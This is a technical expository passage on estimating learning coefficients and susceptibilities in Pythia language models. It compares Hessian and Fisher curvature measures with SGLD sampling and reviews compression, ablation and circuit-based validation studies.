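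To estimate the trace, one draws a vector z of independent standard normal numbers, multiplies it by the matrix F and takes the dot product of z with the result. On average this equals the trace, because each squared entry of z averages 1 and each product of two different entries averages 0. The error depends on the spectrum: averaging over 64 random vectors gives a typical error of 18 percent if a single eigenvalue dominates, and about 0.6 percent if a thousand equal eigenvalues make up the trace.

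Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix, and rescaling it each time, aligns it with the steepest direction and gives the largest eigenvalue. The Lanczos method uses the same kind of products but makes each new vector perpendicular to all earlier ones and records the results in a small matrix, which is 32 by 32 after 32 steps. A weighted sum over the small matrix's eigenvalues approximates the corresponding sum over the full spectrum. One run therefore gives the effective number of parameters at every value of nβ/γ, whereas a sampler would need a new chain for each value.

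Ji and colleagues used four random starting vectors and 32 steps for each component of Pythia-1B at each checkpoint, for a total of 2.8 million products. At a high nβ/γ of one million, results from different starting vectors typically varied by 1.4 percent. The method reproduced the exact sums on a two-layer transformer small enough for them to be calculated.

How much compute these measures save over SGLD depends on how many sampling steps they replace. On Pythia-6.9B, estimating the trace with 64 vectors and one batch of text would take about as much compute as 128 sampling steps. That is about a third of the 400 steps that Urdshals and colleagues ran, and about 1 percent of the steps in four chains long enough for the flattest directions to settle. Lanczos takes more memory because it stores earlier vectors to keep each new one perpendicular to them. At four bytes per value, storing 32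 vectors takes 880 gigabytes for the whole of Pythia-6.9B and 17 gigabytes for one of its MLP blocks.

The rank and the log-determinant are harder to obtain. Thirty-two points aren't enough to tell whether a small eigenvalue is 10⁻¹² or exactly zero, and the rank depends on the difference. In practice one has to choose a cutoff below which eigenvalues count as zero, which raises the same problem as choosing nβ/γ.

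### Losses that curvature misjudges

The loss u⁴ is the simplest example of Hessian measures failing. Its second derivative, 12u², is zero at the minimum, so the Hessian's trace, largest eigenvalue and rank are all zero, as they would be for a parameter the model never uses. But the points with loss below ε lie within ε^(1/4) of the minimum, so the learning coefficient λ is 1/4.

The Hessian of the loss u²v² is also zero at the origin. The region where this loss is below ε is a cross along the two axes. Within the square where u and v each range from −1 to 1, the cross has an area of 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 with a multiplicity of 2.

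Ji and colleagues give a tiny circuit that produces this loss. Its output is a + b − ab, with a and b both equal to 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1 because the other acts as a backup, but setting both to 0 changes the output to 0. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error is u²v². The loss is therefore completely flat in a when b is fixed at 1, and in b when a is fixed at 1. Neither curvature nor an LLC for each parameter alone can detect the backup, but the joint LLC can.

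Measuring one component at a time can also create a flat minimum where the whole model has none. For example, the loss (y + x²)² has λ = 1/2, which matches half the rank of its Hessian at the origin. With y fixed at zero, the loss becomes x⁴, so λ falls to 1/4 and the second derivative at the minimum is zero.

Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, tested whether sampling can detect degeneracy that the Hessian misses. They used a two-parameter model whose loss is zero along a line and at a separate point. On the line, λ is 1/2. Near the point, the loss rises as the eighth power of the distance, so the Hessian is zero but λ is 1/4. Over 500 repetitions with 1,000 examples each, the SGLD estimates clustered around the true values in both places. Each chain ran for 5,000 steps, which is easy to run with only two parameters.

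The log-determinant has a more basic problem. It comes from Laplace's approximation, which treats the loss as a parabola and gives a free energy of

n L_n(w*) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H

A single flat direction makes the last term infinite. Every attention head in Pythia-1B has tens of thousands of flat directions, because multiplying its value weights by an invertible 256 × 256 matrix and its output weights by the inverse leaves its function unchanged. Adding a small constant to every eigenvalue makes the term finite, but its value then depends on an arbitrary choice of constant. With a million flat directions, lowering the constant from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ lowers the log-determinant by 4.6 million.

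The result depends mostly on the repair and very little on the model. Even in a regular model, the log-determinant is part of a term that stays constant as the number of data points n grows, while the parameter count is multiplied by log n.

Curvature also changes when the weights are rescaled. Furman and Lau cite Laurent Dinh and colleagues (2017), who used rescaling in ReLU networks to show that a minimum can be made to look sharp or flat. The same effect appears in the loss (ab − 1)², which depends only on the product of the two weights. The trace of the Hessian is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, although the model computes the same function. The LLC is 1/2 at both points. A smooth change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which can't change the power-law exponent that the LLC measures.

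### When half the rank is the answer

Curvature gives the exact LLC under one condition, which Ji and colleagues state in terms of a response map. The map takes a change in a component's parameters to the resulting changes in the model's log-odds, for every possible token at every scored position. Its first derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian. If the Jacobian has the same rank ϱ at the checkpoint and everywhere nearby, then

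λ = ϱ/2

The proof uses the positive probability of every token to bound the KL divergence near the checkpoint between two fixed multiples of the squared length of the response. By the constant rank theorem, a map of constant rank ϱ depends on only ϱ coordinates when they are suitably chosen. In those coordinates the loss behaves like a sum of ϱ squares, and each square contributes one half to the learning coefficient. The Fisher matrix has the same null space as the Jacobian, so its rank is also ϱ.

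The condition excludes two of the earlier examples, u⁴ and u²v². For u⁴, the response is u², whose derivative 2u has rank 0 at the minimum and rank 1 beside it. For u²v², the response is uv, whose derivative also has rank 0 at the origin and rank 1 elsewhere. For (ab − 1)², the rank is 1 all along the valley, so half the rank correctly gives 1/2.

The rank is plausibly constant around a trained checkpoint, because a drop at exactly that point would be a coincidence unless something in training makes such points more likely. Weight decay, for example, may do this, because it pushes unused weights toward zero, where products such as uv lose rank. Whether the rank is constant is hard to check in a transformer, because the check requires distinguishing very small eigenvalues from zero.

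### The spectra of Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues computed the Fisher spectrum of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, using the bracket strings from their sampling experiments. They measured distances relative to the typical size of the weights in each tensor, so the weights can spread much less at an nβ/γ of 100 here than at the same value in ordinary units.

The table shows how the quadratic LLC estimate grows at the final checkpoint. The middle column compares it with nβ/γ times half the trace, the value it would have if no direction had reached its ceiling of one half. The last column applies these medians to a head with a typical trace of 0.1.

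| nβ/γ | Estimate ÷ trace prediction | Estimate for a typical head |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 140 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 | 540 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 2,150 |

The estimate shifts from being mostly a trace at the top of the table to being closer to a count of constrained directions at the bottom. The count doesn't plateau. It grows by a further factor of about 56 between one million and 100 million, which would take the typical head to roughly 120,000. A head has 2.1 million parameters, so its LLC could be as high as about a million. The rank is the only curvature measure with a theorem connecting it to λ, but nobody can measure it here because the spectrum has no gap to mark where the constrained directions end.

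The trace is easy to measure, but its course over training depends on the units. In units of the final checkpoint's weights, every component's trace falls during training, by a median factor of 9.4, and rises again late. For seven components, Ji and colleagues repeated the measurement in units of the current checkpoint's weights. Half the trace of the MLP block in the third layer developed as follows:

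| Training step | Final checkpoint's units | Current checkpoint's units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| 512 | 1.40 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 8,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 32,000 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 143,000 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Over the whole run, with the same model and text, the trace falls by 82 percent when measured for a fixed displacement of the weights and rises fourfold when measured for a displacement proportional to their size. The results differ because the weights grew during training, so a fixed displacement was a large relative change at the start and a small one at the end. Both measures are reasonable, but a paper that plots only one could show the trace either falling or rising, depending on the units.

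A component's trace can also change when the component itself does not. To attribute each change in the trace to its sources, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that combined layers from an earlier and a later checkpoint. A component's own weights accounted for 21 percent of the change, the layers before it for 35 percent and the layers after it for 44 percent. The late rise came almost entirely from changes in the component's input. A rising trace for one head is therefore weak evidence that something new formed there.

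### How much lies beyond curvature

Ji and colleagues measured what the quadratic approximation leaves out by moving each component's weights in random directions, first by a typical distance r and then by half that distance. If the loss is quadratic, the average rise at r is four times the rise at r/2, so any departure from that ratio comes from higher-order terms. The first of these grows as r⁴, because averaging over opposite directions cancels the cubic term.

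At r = 0.025, or 2.5 percent of a typical weight, the average loss was within 0.04 percent of the parabola. The gap grew to 2.5 percent at r = 0.2 and 10 percent at r = 0.4. At r = 0.4, most components had some draws outside the region where predictions stay the same.

These random displacements mostly test low values of nβ/γ, where the loss has a weak effect. For higher values, Ji and colleagues drew displacements from the Gaussian that the quadratic approximation predicts, which is narrow in steep directions and wide in flat ones. They tested 33 components at 28 checkpoints. At nβ/γ = 10,000, the highest value they tested with these displacements, the share of the estimate not due to curvature had a median of 0.032 percent and was below 0.33 percent in nine cases out of ten.

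That figure was measured at r = 0.0125 and would be larger in a wider neighbourhood. With nβ/γ held at 100, doubling r from 0.0125 to 0.025 raised the share about fourfold, from 0.013 to 0.049 percent. The approximation is also worse early in training. For the first MLP block at r = 0.05, the measured coefficients imply an excess of about 5 percent at step 512 and 0.1 percent at the end. Curvature is therefore least reliable for studying how structure first forms, although an error of 5 percent is still small compared with the effect of choosing different units.

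### Agreement with ablation

A measure that takes little compute is useful only if it tracks something that matters in the model. At the final checkpoint, local LLC estimates had a rank correlation of 0.64 with ablation effects on bracket strings. The correlation held within both kinds of component, at 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLP blocks. On natural text, the correlation was 0.16 overall and −0.18 among the heads.

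The low correlation on natural text may be partly due to noise, because that text had only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings. It also depends on the units, and was 0.56 when every weight had the same absolute spread. The size of the ablation does not explain it, because reducing each component's output by only 1 percent still gave a correlation of 0.19. Ablation changes a component in a single direction, while the estimate averages over millions of directions, and on natural text the two are apparently only weakly related.

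The Fisher trace would have given the same results with about a fifteenth of the compute. It ranked the components almost exactly as the sampled estimates did, with correlations of 0.997 on bracket strings and 0.999 on natural text. Each sampled estimate took at least 3,072 evaluations of the full dataset, while the trace took 32 matrix-vector products.

Changes in a component's trace between neighbouring checkpoints correlated with changes in its ablation effect. The median correlation was 0.51 after controls for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97 percent of components, and a smaller measurement on new strings gave a similar result.

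Much of the agreement comes from a trend that the whole model shares. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's trace with the median ablation curve of all components instead of its own, the correlation was still 0.50. With the curve of a randomly chosen other component, it was 0.26. The trace can therefore help date when the whole model becomes more sensitive, but it is poor at identifying which component is responsible.

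Two other curvature measures are more specific to individual components. The first is the curvature in the direction that scales a component's output up or down. Its changes correlated at 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect and at only 0.12 with the shared curve. It needs just a few forward passes, but it is close to a small ablation, so it partly agrees with the ablation effect by construction. The second is the number of constrained directions at nβ/γ = 1,000,000, which correlated at 0.40 with a component's own ablation curve and at 0.13 with the shared one.

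The count's correlation was 0.47 among the 118 components outside the bracket circuit, but only 0.09 among the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows more important mainly because directions that were already constrained become steeper. This steepening raises the trace but not the count. Since the count is closer than the trace to the theoretical LLC, a perfect LLC measurement might also miss the strengthening of a circuit that has already formed.

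Curvature also measures redundancy poorly. At step 32,000, removing all eight heads of the first layer lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, out of 3.55, while the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Changes in the sum of the eight traces correlated with the summed effects of the single ablations (0.71) but not with the effect of the joint ablation (0.03). To capture such interactions, Ji and colleagues measured how scaling one component alters the network's response to scaling another. On new strings, this measure correlated with the part of a joint ablation's effect that single ablations don't explain at about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit, compared with 0.05 for control pairs, so it does detect interactions, but only weakly.

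### Whether curvature can replace sampling

The argument for using curvature is that a sampler at usable settings only adds up curvatures, and uses more compute to do it. Lau and colleagues point out that averaging the loss over a Gaussian around the checkpoint gives approximately half the Hessian's trace times the variance. They object that the localized posterior of a singular model is not Gaussian, which is correct in theory. But in the Pythia-1B measurements that stayed local and converged, the draws followed the Gaussian pull so closely that this made no practical difference. For measurements of this kind, the trace is the better choice because it gives the same ranking with less compute and no convergence problems.

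One reply is that λ concerns a limit, and curvature can miss part of λ even when computed exactly. In the earlier example of a deep linear network with ten layers of width 1,000, λ is 443,750, but half the rank of the Hessian at the most degenerate minimum is only 375,000. The difference comes from the capacity the network doesn't use, which contributes to λ but has no curvature at that minimum. If the matrix to be learned is zero, the Hessian there is zero, while λ is 275,000. Samplers have come close to the exact values of λ at minima of this kind, so they can measure more than curvature.

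But they did so under conditions that no one has reproduced on a language model. For their larger networks, Furman and Lau used an nβ/γ of about 72,000 and chains of 50,000 steps, while the Pythia measurements by Urdshals and colleagues used 0.1 and at most 200 steps. This reply is therefore a defense of the LLC as a quantity and a good reason to develop better samplers, but it doesn't show that existing estimates for large models contain the missing part.

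Another argument for sampling is that real chains travel much further than the region where the loss is quadratic. On Pythia-1B they clearly did, and their estimates contain information that curvature lacks. With the trace held fixed, the SGLD estimates for single components still correlated with the quartic term at 0.50. They also tracked the probe for bracket distance, which no local measure correlated with above 0.20. Curvature therefore can't reproduce the chains' output, but that output is hard to interpret because the sampled models had lost most of their ability to do the task.

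The objection that the trace depends on coordinates is correct, but it also applies to sampled estimates. In the example with the loss (ab − 1)², a settled chain with nβ/γ = 0.1 gives 0.14 at a = b = 1 and 0.48 at a = 10, because the pull toward the checkpoint is equally strong for both weights. At nβ/γ = 1,000, both estimates are within 0.001 of one half. Furman and Lau's estimates stayed the same under rescaling, but only with step sizes chosen by hand to undo it. Sampled estimates become independent of coordinates when nβ/γ is high, but the published measurements on large models have not reached such values.

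On this evidence, curvature is a good substitute for the local estimates that researchers can now obtain, but neither measures λ. Anyone who uses the trace should plot it in both sets of units and treat a trend that appears in only one as a result of the choice of units. Comparing the average rise in loss at r and r/2 is also useful. A ratio near 4 means the parabola describes the average well, while the ratio for u⁴ and u²v² is 16. But in a component with millions of parameters, the ratio can be very close to 4 even if thousands of directions are quartic, because the steep quadratic directions dominate the average.

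## Learning coefficients measured on models up to 6.9 billion parameters

A curvature measure and a sampled estimate can agree while both differ from the true LLC. Exact values are available only for special cases. Lau and colleagues compared estimates with theory on deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, but Pythia-6.9B has 69 times as many parameters and a very different structure. For a large transformer, researchers can only compare the estimate with something measured in another way.

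Urdshals and colleagues tested whether models with a higher LLC are harder to compress. The reasoning is that if a model uses only a small part of its capacity, its weights should tolerate a lot of rounding or trimming before its predictions get worse. They used nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. The study, by researchers at Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, came out in October 2025 and later appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

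### From description length to bits per parameter

The theory starts from the minimum description length principle, which measures complexity by the length of a message. Suppose a sender must transmit n examples to a receiver who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. The sender first describes a parameter setting, then sends the examples in a code based on that setting's predictions. Describing the parameters more precisely lengthens the first part of the message but shortens the second.

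The volume law gives the length of the first part. If the parameters that are good enough fill a fraction V of the parameter space, naming that region takes about log₂(1/V) bits, so a large region is cheap to name. The best tolerance shrinks like 1/n, because n examples can't distinguish between parameter settings that are closer than that. Substituting ε = 1/n into the volume law gives an excess message length of

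λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded. The comparison is with a code built from the true data distribution. With a million examples, each unit of λ costs about 20 bits. A regular model with 1,000 parameters has λ = 500 and needs about 10,000 bits, while a singular model of the same size with λ = 100 needs about 2,000.

Urdshals and colleagues prove that a code with this length exists if the examples are independent and some parameter setting exactly reproduces the true distribution. They call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. They work around it by treating each context-length chunk of text as one example, which is reasonable for the pretraining loss. The theory doesn't cover what a model gains from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

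To connect this result to rounding, they use a less formal argument. Rounding every weight to a grid with spacing h divides the parameter space into cells of volume h^d, where d is the number of parameters. A cell can fit inside the region of acceptable loss only if its volume is no larger than that of the region, which is roughly ε^λ. The number of grid intervals per weight grows like 1/h, so the number of bits needed per weight is approximately

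b = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

For a fixed tolerance, the bits per weight should therefore rise in a straight line with λ.

Comparing volumes is the weak step, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still have the wrong shape. Suppose two weights u and v lie between 0 and 1, the loss is (u − 0.5)² regardless of v, and the tolerance is 0.0001. The acceptable region is a strip 0.02 wide and 1 long, with an area of 0.02. A square cell with the same area has sides of 0.14, so rounding can move u by up to 0.07 and raise the loss by 0.005, which is 50 times the tolerance. An ideal code would use all its bits for u, but an ordinary grid has the same spacing for both weights.

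The formula also predicts too few bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.5 nats, for which log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. Since λ is at most d/2, this is never more than half a bit. With their LLC estimates, which are only in the hundreds, it is about 0.00000004 bits for Pythia-6.9B. Even the coarsest grid they define, which has three values, takes more than one bit per weight. Most of the bits must therefore come from terms that the formula leaves out, such as the constant c in the volume law, which depends on how steep the constrained directions are. The experiment can test whether the relationship is linear, but it can't confirm the slope that the theory predicts.

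### What compression did to the models

In the main experiment, Urdshals and colleagues rounded each weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid from −m to m, so weights outside that range became −m or m. With n_q intervals, the spacing is m/(n_q/2 − 1). For example, if m is 0.1 and n_q is 12, the spacing is 0.02, so a weight of 0.053 becomes 0.06 and a weight of 0.15 becomes 0.1. They searched for the m that gave the lowest loss, because a grid wide enough to cover a few very large weights would leave most weights with only a few distinct values.

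The critical n_q is the smallest number of intervals that keeps the rise in loss within 0.5 nats. A rise of that size typically lowers the probability of the correct next token to about 61 percent of its original value. The 0.5 tolerance was chosen because the loss curves bend sharply around there. Other tolerances gave similar results.

The critical n_q rose with the LLC estimate, and straight lines fitted to the points accounted for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98). The fits cover selected ranges of checkpoints, and the plots show the excluded points in a fainter shade. If the ranges were chosen because their points lie on a line, a high R² is partly guaranteed. It is also unclear whether the LLC estimate is linearly related to n_q or to the number of bits, log₂ n_q. The formula implies a linear relationship with bits, but Urdshals and colleagues describe it in terms of n_q in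 one place and bits in another. The two relationships are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

Their other compression methods gave weaker results:

| Method | Change to the weights | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, best range | Rounding to the grid with the lowest loss | Linear over selected checkpoints, R² of 0.98 or more |
| Quantization, full range | Rounding to a grid that reaches the largest weight | Critical n_q rises, but lines fit less well |
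| Factorization | Low-rank approximation of some matrices | Mostly as expected, but flat for Pythia-6.9B late in training |
| Relative noise | Gaussian noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerated noise mostly falls, as expected |
| Absolute noise | The same amount of Gaussian noise on every weight | No simple relation |
| Pruning | Removal of random attention heads, then retraining | No comparison, because the loss curves were too rugged |

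Factorization keeps only the largest singular values of a weight matrix and stores the result as a product of thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix reduced to 512 singular values takes about a quarter of the original space. The critical compression fraction is the share of the model's parameters that remains when the loss has risen by 0.5 nats, so a higher fraction means a less compressible model. In the smaller models this fraction is always close to 1, because most of their parameters are in the embedding matrices, which the procedure does not compress.

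For Pythia-6.9B, the critical fraction stopped rising late in training while the LLC estimate continued to grow. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that the tolerance may be the reason, because late in training this model's loss curve bends at a rise of 1 to 1.5 nats. They may be right, but the relationship between the two still fails at the standard tolerance in the largest model they tested.

The pruning experiment was unlikely to give a clear answer. It removed heads at random, so the result depended on which heads were removed. It then retrained the model for 1,000 steps, so the final loss reflects both how well the model recovers and how much of its capacity it was using.

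### Two quantities that both rise during training

The LLC estimate and the critical n_q both increase over training. Any two quantities that do so will be correlated, and a high R² isn't surprising. For example, the logarithm and the square root of the training step contain no information about a model, but a straight line relating them has an R² of 0.97 for steps 10,000, 20,000 and so on up to 90,000, and 0.99 without the first point.

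Urdshals and colleagues also plot the critical n_q against the training step. They report that these curves look similar to the ones plotted against the LLC, which they expected because the LLC rises with the step. They found the same for added noise. The published fits therefore don't show that the LLC predicts compressibility better than the training step does.

The two measures could also be related because both can rise with the steepness of the loss landscape. Suppose every curvature in the landscape quadruples while the weights stay in the same range. The true λ doesn't change, but in a quadratic valley where nearly all directions lie below the sampler's threshold, the LLC estimate rises about fourfold. Rounding errors of a given size also raise the loss four times as much, so the grid needs about twice as many intervals.

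The result rules out some failures that would have counted against the theory, such as estimates that were mostly noise or that fell as the models became harder to compress. Urdshals and colleagues describe compressibility as an independent check on LLC estimates at this scale and call the result encouraging. They also warn that the estimates may be systematically biased and that they depend on the sampler's settings.

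A stricter test would control for training time. Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M each have nine additional runs with different random seeds, so one could take all the runs at the same step and check whether those with higher LLC estimates need finer grids. One could also compare changes between neighbouring checkpoints, since a shared slow trend contributes little to them. Points that break the trend would be especially informative, but Urdshals and colleagues left out one of them, the suspect Pythia-14M checkpoint at step 90,000.

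### Smooth curves without stages

The LLC estimate rises smoothly with training in the six models with 160 million parameters or more, but not in the three with 14 to 70 million. The smooth rise is a problem for developmental work because it has no plateaus, which Hoogland and colleagues use as candidate stage boundaries.

Large models may learn so many things that the steps overlap and become hard to distinguish. Suppose 100 structures form at evenly spaced times, each taking 5 percent of the run and adding 3 to an LLC estimate that ends at 300. About five are forming at any moment, so the total rises almost steadily. Each structure accounts for only 1 percent of the final estimate, which sampling error could easily hide. In that case, stages might still exist in particular components or on particular kinds of text, but the LLC of the whole model would be a poor way to detect them.

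The measurements may also have started too late. Induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text, are the best-known example of a structure that forms abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that they formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training in the models where researchers first studied this. At Pythia's batch size, that is about steps 1,200 to 2,400, and the compression study's first checkpoint is at step 2,000. If Pythia follows a similar schedule, much of the change happened before the first checkpoint.

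The estimator itself might be causing the smooth rise. When its chains travel too far from the checkpoint, the curve of estimates can look like the loss curve upside down, so the estimate rises smoothly as the loss falls smoothly. The published curves aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A model can also change a lot internally while the curve stays smooth. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed how Pythia-1B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The model learned agreement early, at first with a diffuse collection of neurons. Two attention heads controlled the behavior early in training and a different head controlled it later, and the circuit kept reorganizing after performance had stabilized. The circuit also shrank during training while the LLC estimate for the whole model rose, so a rising estimate doesn't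 mean that every part of the model is growing. In ten training runs of Pythia-410M, the heads responsible for agreement also often shifted.

### Tests against known circuits

The most direct check is to find a circuit without using the LLC, then see whether the LLC changes when the circuit forms. Wang and colleagues had linked the LLCs of single attention heads to the heads' roles, but only in a two-layer transformer. The most thorough test on Pythia-1B so far is by Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, who didn't develop the estimator.

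Their test depends on identifying the bracket circuit correctly, which they did without using any geometric measure. They located the part of the activations that records which brackets are open, then removed it from the components that write it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 percent, so the model does rely on this information.

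They also needed a variable that the model learns during training. Nesting depth was unsuitable because a linear probe could already read it from the untrained network, with an R² of 0.86. The distance to the last unmatched opening bracket was a better choice, since the probe's R² rose from 0.03 to 0.68 over training.

Before any controls, the SGLD estimates for single components had a median correlation of 0.71 with this development. Almost none of that correlation remained when changes between neighbouring checkpoints were compared, so most of the agreement came from a slow trend. The compression study doesn't report a correlation between such changes.

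The estimates also depended little on the text. Component estimates on bracket strings and on natural text containing brackets had a median correlation of about 0.90. Part of this correlation probably arises because attention heads and MLP blocks differ greatly in size. Still, an estimate that hardly changes with the text is unlikely to be specific to one circuit.

Curvature measured close to the checkpoint has a similar limitation. Over training, the Fisher traces of two components had a median rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.47 for the effects of ablating them, so their curvature changed much more in unison than their roles did. A convincing test of the LLC would therefore need a control, such as a component outside the circuit or a period when the circuit isn't changing, where the estimate should move less if it is tracking the circuit.

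A related measure has given more promising results. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) measures how the losses on different tokens correlate across a sampler's draws. In the public Pythia checkpoints, these correlations seemed to respond to induction, but the checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 were too far apart to follow the change. So the researchers retrained Pythia-14M from scratch and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. The correlations between repeated parts of a sequence rose together with a standard score for induction heads, while the other heads stayed inactive. The induction score began to rise slightly earlier, so the correlations gave no advance warning.

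This suggests that a measurement on particular tokens, taken at closely spaced checkpoints, can change when a circuit forms. But the evidence comes from a model with 14 million parameters and doesn't involve the LLC.

### Timaeus on tractability

In a review of its work in 2024, Timaeus wrote that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". It explained that splitting the data and the model across machines keeps memory use manageable, so anyone who can train a model can also sample around it. It also found that a few hundred draws from a handful of chains often give consistent measurements even for large models, and that step sizes adapted from RMSProp make the results less sensitive to the settings.

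The claim about memory and compute has held up, since computing a full curve for Pythia-6.9B is practical. The claim about the number of draws is weaker, because short chains from the same checkpoint can give similar estimates before any of them has converged. By October 2025, the harder question was what the sampler's output meant. The compression study, co-written by several Timaeus researchers, lists "several serious problems" with current practice, including unrealistic values for large networks. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, still says that LLC jumps have been tracked only in relatively small networks, with preliminary validation.

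Timaeus wrote that its basic research didn't establish whether the techniques would work on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. It planned to reach tens of billions in 2025, and possibly hundreds. The largest models in the measurements that Ji and colleagues cited in November 2026 have 6.9 billion and 9 billion parameters.

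## Susceptibilities measured on models up to 9 billion parameters

A susceptibility is easier to test than an LLC estimate because it predicts how a measured quantity will change when the training data change. A researcher can change the data, retrain the model and check the prediction.

### From draws to a susceptibility

The sampler runs as it does for an LLC, but at each recorded draw the researcher also computes the loss on every example of interest and the value of every observable. To get the susceptibility of an observable φ to an example, the researcher subtracts the average loss L from the example's loss at each draw, takes the covariance of this difference with φ over the draws, and flips the sign.

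Suppose φ is the loss on a set of test questions, and the researcher wants to know how two training examples, A and B, affect it. Five draws might give these numbers:

| Draw | φ | L | Loss on A | A − L | Loss on B | B − L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
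| 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The values of φ differ from their mean by −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and those of A − L by −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.2. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 0.09. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of draws, gives a covariance of 0.0225, so the susceptibility to A is −0.0225. Draws that are bad at A also tend to be bad at the test questions, so more training on A should lower the loss on those questions. The same calculation for B gives +0.015, so more training on B should raise that loss.

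Multiplying this value by nβ and by the share of the data that changes gives the predicted change. At nβ = 30, replacing 1 percent of the training data with copies of A should lower the posterior average of φ by about 0.007.

Adding a constant to φ or to a loss doesn't change a covariance, so a susceptibility doesn't depend on the checkpoint's own loss as a baseline. Kreer and colleagues note that their closely related measure is defined at any checkpoint, even one that isn't at a minimum. On a slope, however, the chain still moves downhill, which affects the covariance.

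### Why a covariance is noisier than a mean

An LLC estimate is an average, and averages over many draws settle quickly. In a settled chain with λ = 100, 400 independent draws give the average excess loss to within about 0.5 percent. The error in a covariance depends instead on how strongly the two quantities are correlated. If the draws are roughly normal and the correlation is ρ, the typical error relative to the covariance is

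√((1 + ρ²)/N) / ρ

where N is the number of independent draws. With 400 draws, the error is 11 percent for a correlation of 0.5 and 50 percent for a correlation of 0.1. Reducing the second figure to 10 percent would take about 10,000 draws.

A chain that hasn't settled can also make two losses look related because both are still rising, even if their fluctuations are unrelated. If φ and A − L each rose steadily by 0.3 nats during the run, the rise alone would add 0.0075 to the covariance, a third of the value for A in the table. Subtracting L removes only the part of the rise that all examples share.

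*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* computes the recorded losses on separate data from the data used to drive the sampler, and gives each chain its own data and noise. The spread between chains then provides a standard error for each susceptibility. With only four chains, that standard error is uncertain by about 40 percent.

Averaging over many similar examples reduces the error less than it would if each example had its own draws. Because all the examples share the same draws, a chance pattern in those draws shifts the susceptibilities of similar examples in the same direction.

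### What recording the losses adds

The extra compute depends on how many examples have their losses computed at each recorded draw. In *Patterning in Practice*, the reward-model study by Wang and colleagues, the four chains took 12,000 gradient steps in total on batches of 16 examples, or 192,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. Computing the losses of 74,508 training examples at each of 400 draws takes about 30 million forward passes. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, recording the losses took roughly 50 times as much compute as running the chains. Chains ten times as long, with the same number of recorded draws, would have added less than a fifth to the total. The losses take up only about 120 megabytes of storage at four bytes each.

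The choice of observable matters even more, because component observables need a separate set of chains for each component, while losses on different question sets can share a single set of chains.

### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

*Towards Spectroscopy* used component observables to find which predictions a model handles similarly. The researchers took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in total. For each token, they computed the susceptibilities of 32 components of Pythia-14M. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar lists of 32 susceptibilities.

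To find clusters, they linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for sets with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a set's links that lead outside it. They began each search at a random token and removed the tokens it had covered before starting the next. They found 510 clusters of at least 20 tokens. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described more than 90 percent of their tokens.

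The clusters depend on how a token is used as well as on the token itself. An asterisk used for multiplication falls in different clusters from one used for emphasis, and opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones. Different tokens with the same role can also share a cluster, as "will", "must", "should" and "would" do after a subject.

As an outside check, the researchers compared the clusters with the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A cluster counted as matched if some feature was unusually active on the target token in at least 80 percent of the contexts sampled from the cluster. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 percent) matched.

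The autoencoders came from Pythia-70M because none were available for the 14M model. They had 32,768 features in each of three layers, which gives each cluster many chances to match one. But most of the matching features were active on less than 5 percent of tokens from other clusters, so they were quite specific. The unmatched clusters aren't necessarily spurious, because several features can be active on the same token while the clustering puts each token in only one cluster.

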